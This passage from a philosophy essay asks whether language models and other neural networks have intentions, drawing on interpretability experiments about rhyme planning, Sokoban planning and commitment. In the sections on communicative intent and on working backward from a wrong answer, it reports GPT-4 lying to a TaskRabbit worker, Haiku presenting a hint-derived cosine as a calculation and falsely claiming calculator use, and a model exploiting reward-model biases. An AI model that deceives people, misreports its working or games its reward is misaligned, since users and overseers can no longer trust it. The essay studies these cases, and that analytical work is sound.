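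The defender therefore needs a more realist version, and *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) provides one. List treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. A mental state controls an action only if it makes the difference, meaning that the agent wouldn't act without that state and would still act with it in other, similar circumstances.

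The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to testing both parts of that condition, since researchers suppressed "rabbit" in one poem and injected it into others. List is writing about whole systems, not single features, but a defender of this view can apply the idea to features too.

She also has a good reason to look inside the system. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss Blockhead, an imaginary machine that Ned Block described in 1981. Blockhead converses like an adult by looking up every reply in a vast list its programmers prepared. The intentional stance would predict its replies very well, yet most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. If intention requires a represented target that shapes the steps toward it, Blockhead has no intentions, because its programmers did all the planning.

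On the strongest version of the minimal account, a system intends an outcome if it represents that outcome, the representation changes what the system does, and the intermediate steps suit the outcome because of that representation. Experiments can count against a claim that a system meets these conditions. For example, a defender of the account should deny that Llama-3.1-70B had an intention at the newline, where the rhyme could be read from the model's internal state but had almost no effect on what it wrote.

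This helps with a difficulty that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises about applying Dennett's approach to language models. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can safely guess that an animal wants to eat and to avoid danger, but we are usually unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two could explain what it writes. The "rabbit" features give some evidence about the model's goal before it has written any of the line, although only about a goal as small as one word.

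*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the stance is a harmless shortcut for thermostats but causes confusion with language models, because their output is sophisticated enough that people keep using the stance after it has stopped being useful. That is a fair warning about people who find empathy in a chatbot's replies, but it has less force against this version of the stance, because the case for Haiku's planned rhyme doesn't depend on how human the couplet sounds.

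### What a speaker intends by a sentence

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without intending anything by them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that this criticism conflates two kinds of intent. A speaker has semantic intent if her words come from an internal representation of what she means. Pragmatic intent concerns what she might achieve by producing the sentence, and Piantadosi and Hill treat it as a question about goal-directed planning. They thought language models probably already planned implicitly, by representing the current situation and evaluating the consequences of what they might write.

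The evidence they cited concerned how models represent beliefs and situations, so the later work on rhyme tests a part of their guess that they couldn't. That work supports the idea that models plan better than it supports the idea that they evaluate consequences. When researchers injected "green", Haiku wrote toward it even though it ruined the rhyme, which is about the most obvious consequence a poet would check. "Rabbit" is also only part of the sentence, whereas pragmatic intent concerns the sentence's purpose, such as amusing a reader.

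Millière and Buckner require more than steering toward a target. They describe communicative intentions as fairly determinate, stable over time, consistent with the speaker's other intentions and beliefs, and often nested. For example, a philosophy lecturer intends to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of intending to teach her students. They doubt that models of GPT-4's generation had such intentions, partly because a model that gives accurate facts about birds when prompted to answer as a scientist may claim that birds are robots when prompted to answer as a conspiracy theorist.

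Millière and Buckner allow that language models may have something analogous to communicative intentions in a limited sense. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-4 asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. People had set the goal, but the lie emerged as an intermediate step. Millière and Buckner point out that this is an anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine.

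The rhyme experiments are better controlled, because researchers changed the target and then checked whether the line changed with it. They also bear on another of Millière and Buckner's worries, that there may be no fact about what a model means. If it writes "She left the company in a strong position", we may be unable to say whether it meant that the company or the departing executive was in the strong position. There was at least a fact about where Haiku's couplet was heading, and it lay in the model's activity at the newline. The couplet lacks the lie's connection to another person, though, since nothing in the experiment suggests that "rabbit" was there to affect a reader.

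*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an even weaker proposal, Attah's argument that language models may have communicative intentions in the sense of "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". The overview questions whether a rich space of possible outputs is enough. That doubt seems right, since a lottery machine has a very large number of possible outputs and steers toward none of them.

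### Route planners and missiles

If the minimal account is correct, a car's route planner intends to reach its destination. Whether a homing missile intends to hit an aircraft depends on how it works. A missile that only turns toward the heat it detects is responding to where the aircraft is now, and doesn't represent any later state. But if it calculates where it will meet the aircraft and steers for that point, then on this account it intends to hit the aircraft.

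The defender can accept that the missile has an intention. List thinks that a system's agency can be rich or narrow, and Dennett calls the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial". The missile's intention would be narrower still, with one target and one way of reaching it. This sounds odd, but it isn't clear what problem it causes, since we can still hold the people who fired the missile responsible.

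If the defender excluded the missile because its guidance rule predicts its path well enough without an intentional explanation, a system's intentions would depend on how much its observers know. If researchers could one day predict all of Haiku's couplets from its weights, Haiku would lose its intentions without having changed. List avoids this problem because he treats our need for an intentional explanation as a sign of agency, not as what makes something an agent. But a defender who follows him has to count the missile as having intentions.

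### Planning that people don't notice

People are a harder test, because we can compare their internal planning with what they uncontroversially intend. If you say "tea" and then "too", you will probably notice your lips are already rounded on the "t" of "too", ready for the vowel. The coming vowel shapes the consonant before it, much as "accountant" shapes "an". Someone who says "too" intends to say that word, but she would be surprised to hear that she also intended to round her lips on the "t".

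Similarly, a person picking up an upside-down glass to fill it will often grip it with her thumb pointing down, which is awkward at first but leaves her hand comfortable once the glass is upright. The final posture explains the grip, yet she may never have thought about either.

Brozzo's *Motor Intentions* reviews evidence that the brain represents movements before making them. A musician can make up to 16 finger strokes a second, which is too fast for feedback from one stroke to guide the next, so the brain presumably encodes the sequence in advance. A blindfolded patient with no feeling in one leg could still bend that knee to whatever angle the experimenter requested. In monkeys, some neurons in the premotor cortex are active only for a precision grip, some only for a whole-hand grip, and others for grasping in general.

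These representations stand for a movement and help cause it, and in cases like the glass they also shape what comes before it. If that is enough for intention, people have a great many intentions they know nothing about. A critic will say this refutes the minimal account.

### Three levels of intention

Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, would accept the extra intentions. She distinguishes distal, proximal and motor levels of intention. In one of her examples, someone puts a plate of chocolate cake on her desk, and she decides to eat it when she finishes the section she is writing. This is a distal intention, which is close to what Bratman means by an intention.

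When the time comes, a proximal intention fits the plan to the situation in front of her, including the particular plate and fork. It guides her actions at the speed of conscious perception and thought. Motor intentions work faster. Brozzo explains that they are responsible for the precision and smoothness of a movement, which here would include how her fingers close on the fork.

On Pacherie's view, the person who picks up the glass intends her grip, but at the motor level. We find this surprising because we usually think of distal intentions, such as a decision to change careers. The defender can then say that a planned rhyme is also a modest kind of intention, without suggesting that it resembles such a decision.

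Brozzo objects that some of Pacherie's motor intentions aren't intentions at all. She argues that intentions should be open to reason, which requires that a person can become conscious of what they represent, and that some of these states fail this test. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue that motor representation is neither merely a variety of intention nor merely something that enables purposive action. If they are right, a state can help give an action its purpose without being an intention, which directly challenges premise 5.

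This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "intention". Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, describe the three-level model as bringing together philosophical work on intention and empirical work on motor control. Someone with that purpose has a reason to use one term for both grips and decisions. Others may prefer to keep "intention" for states that a person can give reasons for, and the experiments on neural networks don't count against doing so.

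The "rabbit" features do something like the job of what Pacherie calls a proximal intention, which fits a general plan to the current situation. The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet, and the model has to fit that instruction to the line it has just read. The features are also active when the model reads about rabbits, so they seem to represent a concept and not just a routine for producing the word, which would be closer to Pacherie's motor intentions.

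The resemblance to human intention is weaker once the model has started writing the line. In Pacherie's account, a person with a proximal intention keeps track of what she is doing and adjusts it to improve her chances of success. At the distal level, she also makes sure that how she carries out the plan doesn't defeat her reasons for having it. The experiments on Haiku revealed no comparable check, and the model seemed to finish the "green" lines automatically.

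One failure of this kind wouldn't disqualify Haiku. Pacherie treats consistency as a standard that people's distal intentions ought to meet and often don't. But she thinks this standard makes sense only for someone whose intentions, beliefs and desires are connected in a way that lets them meet it. To show that Haiku has distal intentions, researchers would need to find it dropping or repairing a target because the target no longer served its purpose. For now, the planned rhyme seems to form like a proximal intention and unfold like a motor representation. In Gemma3 27B, where the target is mostly a sound, the speaker's rounded lips are the better comparison for both how the target forms and how it unfolds.

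### Working backward from a wrong answer

It may not matter much whether we call a planned rhyme an intention. The word could be more useful when a model does something wrong, if it helped us predict or fix the failure. Anthropic's researchers found a suitable case in Haiku.

They gave the model a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by five. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. In one version, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's written working then gave the cosine as 0.8, which is what it has to be for the answer to come out as 4. In the attribution graph, the researchers could trace the 8 back to the 4 in the user's hint and to the multiplication by five that was still to come. The model had in effect calculated

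4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

and presented the result as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the working consistently arrived at the new one.

In the version without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. The graph is incomplete, so it may omit something, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines.

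The cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), and five times that is about 3.78, so the hint was wrong. But 0.8 happens to be the correct cosine to one decimal place, so the fault is in how Haiku obtained the number and in presenting it as the result of a calculation.

The hinted case meets the conditions for lookahead planning at least as clearly as the couplet does. The final answer is the target, and the model derives an earlier step from it. The 4 was already in the prompt, so the fact that the model represented it early shows very little. But it is hard to see why the model would divide 4 by five unless 4 served as the answer that the working had to reach. On the minimal account, Haiku intended to arrive at 4 in the hinted case but did not intend to reach any particular answer when it guessed.

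### What calling it intended adds

We can already infer from the graph that a different hint should produce a different cosine. If the claim that Haiku intends to reach the user's answer adds anything, it should let us predict what Haiku does when it can't get there in the usual way. Suppose the prompt supplied the correct cosine. If Haiku is aiming at 4, it might round 3.78 up or introduce an error somewhere else. If it has only learned to divide the hint by the next multiplier, it should give 3.78. The researchers changed the suggested answer but not the means of reaching it, so we don't know which Haiku would do.

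Another Anthropic experiment gives an example of such a prediction succeeding. Researchers gave a model documents about the supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that it had only read about, such as a supposed tendency to give poems higher scores when they end with an extra verse about the poem. One could predict this from the claim that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models, but not from a list of the biases it had been trained to exploit.

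The same model suggested chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, a bias that researchers had trained it on directly. Most of the influence on this suggestion bypassed the features for reward-model biases, as we would expect if it were a habit. So even when a model has a general aim, we can't assume that every answer that fits the aim results from it.

There is also evidence against Haiku having a strong aim to agree with the user. The researchers varied the user's suggested answer to a problem Haiku can solve, which requires the square root of 0.64. Haiku second-guessed itself a little but always reached the correct answer. If it were set on agreeing, it would probably have changed this calculation to match the suggestion too. Perhaps it relies on the hint only when it has nothing better to go on. A person who couldn't work out the cosine might also infer from someone else's answer of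 4 that it was probably about 0.8. She would be using the hint as evidence, and her mistake would be presenting the inference as a calculation.

One could test this by making the hint uninformative, for example by having the user say that 4 was a random guess. If Haiku still worked backward from 4, agreement would be the better explanation. If it stopped, it had probably been treating the hint as evidence.

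The choice of remedy depends on the answer. A calculator should fix the guess, and also the hinted case if Haiku was using the hint as evidence. If Haiku was aiming to agree with the user, it might ignore the calculator's result, so it would be better to keep the user's answer out of the prompt until the model had finished its own working. Another option is to train the model not to go along with wrong hints. But a developer who knew what the 0.8 depends on could choose between these remedies without deciding whether the dependence amounts to an intention.

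It would matter more if Haiku had aimed to mislead the user. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "tactical deception" for actions taken because of their effect on someone else's state of mind. They contrast this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't responding to what the owner believes.

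The comparable experiment would be to tell Haiku that the user is about to check the cosine on a calculator. If the model was trying to make the user believe its working, it should change its approach, perhaps by admitting that it had relied on the hint. The features that the researchers identified in the graph represent numbers and a division, and none concerns the user's beliefs. At most, they are evidence that the model was aiming for the user's answer, which the user already believed.

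Smith and colleagues think developers can deal with excessive agreement by measuring it and adjusting the later stages of training, without first establishing what the model intends. Deliberate deception is more worrying because a model engaged in it might also try to defeat the measurements. But the minimal account doesn't pick out the answers most likely to deceive someone. Haiku's plainest falsehood was its claim to have used a calculator, which it made when it was only guessing.

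## Whether the plan is a commitment

On the minimal account, a system intends to hit a target if it represents the target and steers toward it. Bratman's video-game case is a counterexample if he describes it correctly, because the player steers toward two targets and doesn't intend to hit either. The case also suggests testing whether having a target settles anything for a network.

### Two targets, one hit

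In Bratman's example, a player guides a missile toward a target on a screen. He is good at such games, but this one is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. If he hits the target in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. He then plays two of these games at once, one with each hand. Finally, he learns that the machines are linked and will shut down if both missiles are about to hit, so he can win a reward for hitting either target but can't hit both. He still plays both games, because the better chance of hitting one target is worth the risk of a shutdown.

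Suppose he hits target 1. He adjusted his aim by watching that target and stopped when he saw that he had hit it, so Bratman thinks he hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying just as hard to hit that one. He would then have had two intentions he knew were incompatible, which is irrational. But playing both games is a reasonable strategy, so Bratman concludes that he had neither intention. Perhaps he intended to try for each target, or to hit one of the two.

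According to Bratman, the reward doesn't give the player a good reason to have inconsistent intentions, because to win it he only needs to try to hit each target, without intending to hit each. Bratman also doesn't limit the consistency requirement to intentions about the future. The player may have decided that morning to play the games, as part of a plan for the day, and Bratman sees no reason why the requirement should stop applying once he sits down to play.

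Haiku's couplet about the carrot has a similar structure. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, but the line could end in only one of them. If both were steering the line, the minimal account implies that Haiku intended to end it in "rabbit" and also intended to end it in "habit".

A defender of the account could deny that "habit" had any effect. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" back to "rabbit", and nobody has shown that "habit" influenced the line while "rabbit" was active. Haiku would then resemble a player who can see two targets but aims at only one. Alternatively, the defender could accept that Haiku had both intentions. Bratman's argument relies on the player being reasonable, and we have no independent reason to think that Haiku's targets are consistent. People sometimes have inconsistent intentions, and a network might have them all the time.

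But accepting both makes the claim less interesting. For Bratman, a player who intends to hit target 1 has to give up on target 2, while a player who only intends to try for target 1 does not. If a network's targets never constrain one another in this way, calling them intentions adds nothing to saying that the network steers toward them.

Bratman also looks at whether a person works out how to bring something about. A marathon runner may know that the race will wear down her sneakers, but she doesn't look for ways to wear them down, which is one sign that she doesn't intend to. The model's use of "rabbit" meets this standard fairly well, since the model constructs a line that leads to the word.

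### Partial intentions

Another response to the video game is that the player intends to hit each target, but only partly. In *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), the philosopher Richard Holton develops a notion of partial intention, which relates to full intention much as partial belief relates to full belief. I can think that it may rain tomorrow and that it may not, without contradicting myself. On Holton's view, I can also partly intend two things I know are incompatible.

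In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Archer quotes Holton's definition of a partial intention and his main example. An intention is partial if the person has at least one alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. In the example, you have to return or renew some library books by tonight. You plan to drop them off on the way home, but you know that you will probably forget and cycle straight past, so you also take your laptop to renew them online if you do forget. You partly intend to return the books and partly intend to renew them.

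On this view, Haiku could partly intend "rabbit" and partly intend "habit", since either would complete the rhyme. But the cyclist carries both the books and the laptop, and Archer thinks it would be irrational to leave either behind while keeping both plans. The line Haiku wrote prepares only for "rabbit", since "His hunger was like a starving" leads very awkwardly to "habit". If "habit" were a partial intention, one would expect some preparation for it, such as opening words that kept both endings available. Without that, "habit" looks more like an option the model could have taken.

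Archer also doubts that Holton has explained partial intentions, rather than just described the situations in which people supposedly have them. He thinks we can say the cyclist intends to try each plan. Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, prefers a single full intention. In his example, a person doesn't know which way a set of double doors opens, so she pushes one door while pulling the other. She intends to do both, and to open the doors by one or the other.

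For the couplet, Ginet's approach would attribute to the model an intention to end the line with some rhyming word. This fits Gemma3 27B particularly well, because its target is mostly a sound that many words share. It fits Haiku less well, because although the model may have begun with the general aim of rhyming, "like" sets up "rabbit" in particular and not just any word that rhymes with "grab it".

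*A Preface Paradox for Intention* offers a different theory, in which a person partly intends something to the degree that she has the dispositions characteristic of fully intending it. These degrees should obey the laws of probability. The theory would fit a network that gives "rabbit" a weight of 0.6 and "habit" a weight of 0.4, but it would also fit one that merely expects "rabbit" with probability 0.6. To distinguish an intention from a forecast, we also need to know what happens to the weights when circumstances change.

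### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, turned the idea of sticking to a goal into a formula. An agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* when

PGOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

In Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it has the goal that *p* will be true later, believes that *p* isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal before coming to believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be. They define an intention to do something as, roughly, a persistent goal of having done it while believing that one was about to.

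Cohen and Levesque's definition deals with a puzzle that Drew McDermott had raised about planning programs. A program finds that a woman called Nell is tied to a railway track. It makes a plan to rescue her, predicts that the plan will work, and concludes that she is no longer in danger, so it drops the plan. Under the definition, the agent has to keep the goal until it believes that Nell is actually safe, so expecting the plan to succeed isn't a reason to drop it.

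As it stands, the definition describes a fanatic, who drops a goal only when she believes it is achieved or impossible. Someone buying milk for a guest should stop when she learns that the guest isn't coming, even if she hasn't bought the milk yet and still could. Cohen and Levesque therefore give a second version, with a condition *q* that stands for the reason for having the goal. The agent may also drop the goal if she comes to believe that *q* is false.

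Their theory also requires an agent's goals to be consistent. It represents goals by the set of possible futures the agent has chosen, and a goal has to be true in all of them. If "the line ends in *rabbit*" and "the line ends in *habit*" were both goals, the set would be empty, because the line can't end in both words.

Together with Bratman's account, this suggests three questions to ask about a network's target:

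1. Does the target survive disturbances that give no reason to abandon it?
2. Does it exclude rival targets?
3. Does the network drop it when it no longer serves the end for which the network formed it?

Beliefs appear throughout the formula, and it is controversial whether networks have any. These tests require only that the network has the relevant information and that this information affects what it does.

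### Surviving disturbance

When researchers suppress "rabbit", Haiku writes toward "habit", but this doesn't test how strong its commitment to "rabbit" was. Similarly, if we could delete a traveller's intention to fly home and she then stayed at the hotel, that wouldn't show she had been half-hearted about flying. We would learn more by closing the road to the airport and seeing whether she looked for another way there.

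Finding that the "rabbit" activity is still there at the end of the line also doesn't show that the model is committed to the plan. In a model like Haiku, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing the model writes after the newline can alter its activity at the newline. That activity would persist with or without a commitment, though later tokens can draw on it more or less.

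A fairer test is to insert an unexpected word into the line and see whether the model still reaches the target. The closest existing test is Hanna and Ameisen's counting problem, where the larger Qwen-3 models tended to drop the target number to fit a wrong verb. This only slightly resembles a broken commitment, since keeping the number would have been ungrammatical. In verse, one could supply an opening that suits "rabbit" less well but doesn't rule it out. If the model still ended the line with "rabbit" when another rhyme would have been easier, that would be evidence of commitment to the word.

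Jacopin makes a much stronger claim about commitment in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026, revised July). He argues that language models commit to an answer in their early layers, that certain attention heads then sustain the commitment, and that no later layer corrects it, even if the answer is wrong. He calls this pattern prolepsis, from a Greek word for taking something beforehand.

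According to the July revision, injecting a new rhyme at the newline has no effect in Jacopin's models. The injection works only at the last token of the prompt, so any commitment he found lasts from one layer to another and doesn't have to last while the model writes a line.

To test whether later layers could reverse a commitment, Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a verse whose last line, "And found a hidden passage", was missing its final word. The previous line ended in "about". He suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected "around", which raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. Then he also injected "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, to 51%, while "back" reached only about 0.001%. The attention head that he considers most important for carrying the plan didn't respond to "back" at all.

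He concludes that the commitment is irrevocable, but his test has problems. The attention head is in layer 21, and he injected "back" only from layer 23 onward, so the injection couldn't have affected the head. He also kept injecting "around" in the same layers as "back". The result therefore shows that one injection outweighed another, not that a plan persisted after he stopped injecting "around".

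Jacopin found a different kind of stability in factual recall. When he disturbed the activity that leads a model to answer "Paris", small changes disappeared within a layer or two. Gemma absorbed 92% of the disturbance and Llama 3.2 1B absorbed 81%. To have a lasting effect, a change had to exceed about 1.2 times the distance between the two facts. He found no such threshold for rhymes. As he strengthened an intervention on the rhyme, the model's attention shifted roughly in proportion until the effect levelled off.

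Taken at face value, this means that the model's answer for the capital of France is harder to disturb than its planned rhyme. But we wouldn't say the model is committed to Paris the way a traveller is committed to going there. A marble at the bottom of a bowl also returns to its place after a small push. This kind of stability is better described as inertia, because it doesn't depend on whether there is a reason to change. A commitment should survive a disturbance that is irrelevant to the plan and give way to one that undermines it.

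The comparison with facts is also imperfect. For facts, Jacopin measured how much of the disturbance remained in the model's activations, but for rhymes he measured how much the attention heads changed. A rhyme might resist small disturbances in some way that doesn't show in the attention heads. The main rhyme figures for Gemma also come from a single prompt.

Jacopin also reports that replacing the activity at the words naming a fact's subject changed Llama's answer in 134 of 596 cases when he did it in the first four layers, but never when he did it in the last four. He takes this to mean that the model has made an irrevocable decision by then. A simpler explanation is that attention has already copied the information to the end of the prompt, so changing the original no longer affects the answer. He accepts that later layers may generally preserve whatever is already strong, in which case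 irrevocability wouldn't be specific to planning.

### Excluding rivals

A person who has decided to fly home on Sunday evening stops considering whether to stay until Monday. If planning "rabbit" were a commitment in this sense, it should make the model less responsive to "habit". The model evidently hasn't ruled out "habit" at the newline, because the features for both words are active there.

The exclusion might happen later, as the model writes. After "His hunger was like a starving", the line is unlikely to end in "habit". But that is because of the words already written, and it would be just as unlikely if the model had chosen them one at a time with no ending in mind. Similarly, a player who has hit target 1 can no longer hit target 2, but that doesn't show that he had ruled out target 2 when he began.

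When Jacopin injected a new rhyme without suppressing the old one, attention in the main head shifted only about a thirteenth as much as when he did both. The old rhyme may have been excluding the new one, but suppressing the old rhyme is itself a large change to the model's activity and could account for most of the difference. The figure also comes from one prompt.

Researchers could test for exclusion more directly by strengthening "habit" by a fixed amount, once with "rabbit" active and once with "rabbit" reduced to zero. They should check whether "habit" still influences the choice of words in the middle of the line, rather than compare the probabilities of the two endings, which compete in any case. If "rabbit" blocked that influence, it would do some of what Bratman expects an intention to do.

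Even then, the target would have to exclude alternatives selectively, because a commitment rules out only what is incompatible with it. My intention to fly home rules out taking the afternoon limousine but not reading on the plane. A target that suppressed every other word feature would be strong without being a commitment.

### Dropping a target for a reason

When researchers inject the word "green" as a target, Haiku writes toward it even though it spoils the rhyme. This is the best available evidence on whether the model drops a target that no longer serves its purpose. The model may have no check that rejects unsuitable endings, or the injection may have overwhelmed one.

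If the injection overwhelmed a check, we can infer little from the "green" lines about how the model treats its own targets. Similarly, a person on a powerful drug may ignore considerations she would normally respond to, and it would be a mistake to conclude that she never does.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by injecting a range of words and recording the lowest strength at which the model ends the line with each one. If the model checks its targets against the rhyme, words that rhyme should need less strength than equally common words that don't. If it has no check, rhyming should make little difference. The rhyme sound already activates rhyming words to some extent, so researchers would have to control for that, perhaps by suppressing the sound features first in only some runs.

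A better test would leave the target in place and remove the reason for it. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, *p* would be ending the line in "rabbit", and *q* would be that the line has to rhyme. After the newline, where "rabbit" is already active, the researchers could add an instruction to finish the poem without rhyming. The instruction couldn't change the "rabbit" activity at the newline, but a model that drops a target when the reason for it is gone should stop using that activity. If the line still built up to "rabbit" just as often, the target would be persisting regardless of the reason for it.

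A human poet might keep "rabbit" even so, because it suits the carrot. The experiment would therefore need several couplets in which the planned word had little in its favor except the rhyme. None of the experiments on rhyme has included a change of this kind, so the "green" lines give only weak grounds for doubting that Haiku can drop a target for a reason.

### Plans that change in Sokoban

The evidence for something like commitment is better in a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push every box onto a target square but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

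Guez and colleagues (2019) introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Unlike Leela's network, which starts afresh on every turn, it carries its internal state from one move to the next. It learns to play from rewards alone, with no built-in planning procedure or description of how boxes move.

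Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, studied a version with 1.29 million parameters, about 1% of the size of Leela's. It solved more levels when they made it wait a few moves before acting. It sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, but did this less when made to wait, so it seems to have been circling to gain time for planning. They also trained probes to predict its future moves, and could control those moves by changing its internal state in the directions the probes had found.

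In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked at how such plans develop. For each square on the board, they trained a probe to read which of four directions the network would next push a box off that square, or whether it never would. A similar probe read the direction from which the network would next step onto the square. They then held the network still for five moves, giving it 15 runs through its layers. Over those runs, the plan that the probes read increasingly matched the network's later actions.

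The plans also affected what the network did. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. By altering the network's representation of the route, they could usually get it to take the long one. In some ordinary levels, the probes showed the network planning to push a box along a short route, then switching to a longer one because the short one wouldn't work.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores its plan in groups of units, with each group representing one direction. If the unit for "right" is strongly active at a square, the network will push a box right from that square. Connections between these units extend the plan one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along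 it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path replace it.

This network does better than Haiku on all three tests, though not equally well on each. Its internal state changes with every run through the layers, so a plan lasts only if repeated updates preserve it. The plan can also include a delayed move. If the network has to push boxes across the same square twice in different directions, it stores the later push separately until it has made the earlier one. But the board remains visible throughout, so some of the plan's stability may come from working out the same answer again. Briefly changing the stored plan and then leaving the network alone would help to distinguish storage from recalculation. If the altered plan lasted, the network would be relying on what it had stored.

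The network also rules out alternatives. When a box could take either of two paths, the units for the stronger path inhibit those for the weaker one until only one path is left. This is closer to settling a question than anything in the evidence on "rabbit" and "habit". However, the network appears to plan largely box by box, whereas Bratman's requirement applies to everything a person intends. A traveller who has chosen one route to the airport and one to her friend's house still has a problem if she can't be in both places on time.

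The contrast with the "green" lines is clearest in how the Sokoban network revises its plans. It gives up a route because the route no longer leads to the target square, and it keeps trying to get the box there. A committed agent should respond this way when a means fails. We learn less from the experiments about whether the network would give up the end. Researchers could test this by changing a level partway through so that filling one of the target squares becomes pointless. If the network kept pushing a box toward that square, it would be persistent but insensitive to its reason for pushing.

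Bratman argues that people make stable plans because they have limited time to deliberate, and this explanation also fits the Sokoban network well. The network runs through its layers only three times before each move, and it plays better with more runs, so a partly finished plan that it can keep and improve is useful.

But if commitment requires only this, it may be easy to build. We could program a car's route planner to ignore small changes in traffic, stop considering other routes once it has chosen one, and choose again if a road closes. It would then pass much the same tests as the Sokoban network, but most people would still say only the driver intends to arrive.

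## Whether the plan is the model's own

Even a route planner that passed every test of commitment would seem to be carrying out someone else's plan. People who say this might mean that the destination came from the driver, that the device doesn't endorse it, or that the device doesn't know where it is going. These are separate complaints, and the first two can apply to a person who plainly has an intention. A bank clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint gets her goal from the robber and hates it, but she knows what she is doing and intends to open the safe.

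### Where the goal came from

People can intend to achieve goals they got from outside, whether from evolution, their parents or a friend. If a friend asks me for a lift to the station and I agree, I intend to get her there, even though the idea was hers. So although Haiku's goal came from a user and Leela's from its training, that alone doesn't show that the networks are only pursuing other people's goals.

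The objection survives this reply only if I do something with my friend's request that a network doesn't do with a user's. One plausible difference is that I adopt the request as my own goal. I could have refused, and I agreed because I like her or owe her a favour, so the new goal is connected to things I already cared about. In Haiku, perhaps the request simply triggers the writing, and nothing in the network weighs whether to comply. That may be true, but the origin of the goal doesn't tell us, so we would have to study how the network handles requests. Chat models do refuse some requests, so something in them must distinguish those to carry out from those to decline. None of the rhyme experiments tested this.

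Developers, unlike evolution, deliberately chose what the network would aim at, but it is hard to see how that choice could rule out intent. Parents can also choose what their children will aim at. A woman whose family raised her to take over their bakery may have had too little say in her own life, yet she intends to bake the bread every morning. Her upbringing affects how free she is, and perhaps who deserves the blame for what she does.

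The objection also overlooks that the networks themselves produced the specific targets researchers found. The user asked for a rhyme but didn't specify "rabbit", and nobody told Leela to aim for a rook on h4. But a route planner also picks junctions that the driver never mentioned, so the origin of a target seems to be poor evidence either way about whether a system intends it.

### Guiding a movement

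In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt looks at what controls a movement while it is happening. He calls behaviour purposive if it adjusts to compensate for things that would otherwise throw it off course, and he defines an action as a purposive movement that the agent guides. When a person's pupils widen as the light fades, the movement is purposive, but it isn't her action because a mechanism in her eyes guides it.

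He doesn't think guidance requires much sophistication. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider isn't moving them. The spider's walk is its own even if the spider doesn't approve of it or think about it at all.

If we treat the whole network as the agent, Haiku's couplet has something in common with the spider's walk. The "rabbit" activity draws on the model's knowledge of rhyme and affects how the sentence is built, unlike the response of pupils to light, which is largely independent of what the person is trying to do. Nobody has tested whether Haiku compensates for interference, but the Sokoban network finds another route when the first one fails.

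Researchers who inject "green" control much less than the boy does. He moves every leg, while they supply only the word to end on and leave the model to write a line that leads to it. Injecting the word is more like stimulating the spider's brain so that it turns left. The spider would still be moving its own legs, though we might hesitate to say that it had decided to turn.

### Endorsing a goal

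Frankfurt's earlier paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), describes a more demanding kind of ownership. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Another addict may be happy to act on his craving. Frankfurt also describes the wanton, a creature that has desires but doesn't care which one it acts on, and he counts very young children and nonhuman animals as examples.

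Researchers have found nothing in the rhyme or chess circuits that resembles a desire about a desire. Leela's last layers can override a winning line in favour of a safer move, but this is one preference outweighing another, which could also happen in a wanton. The late feature in Haiku that works against "rabbit" may only regulate the model's confidence.

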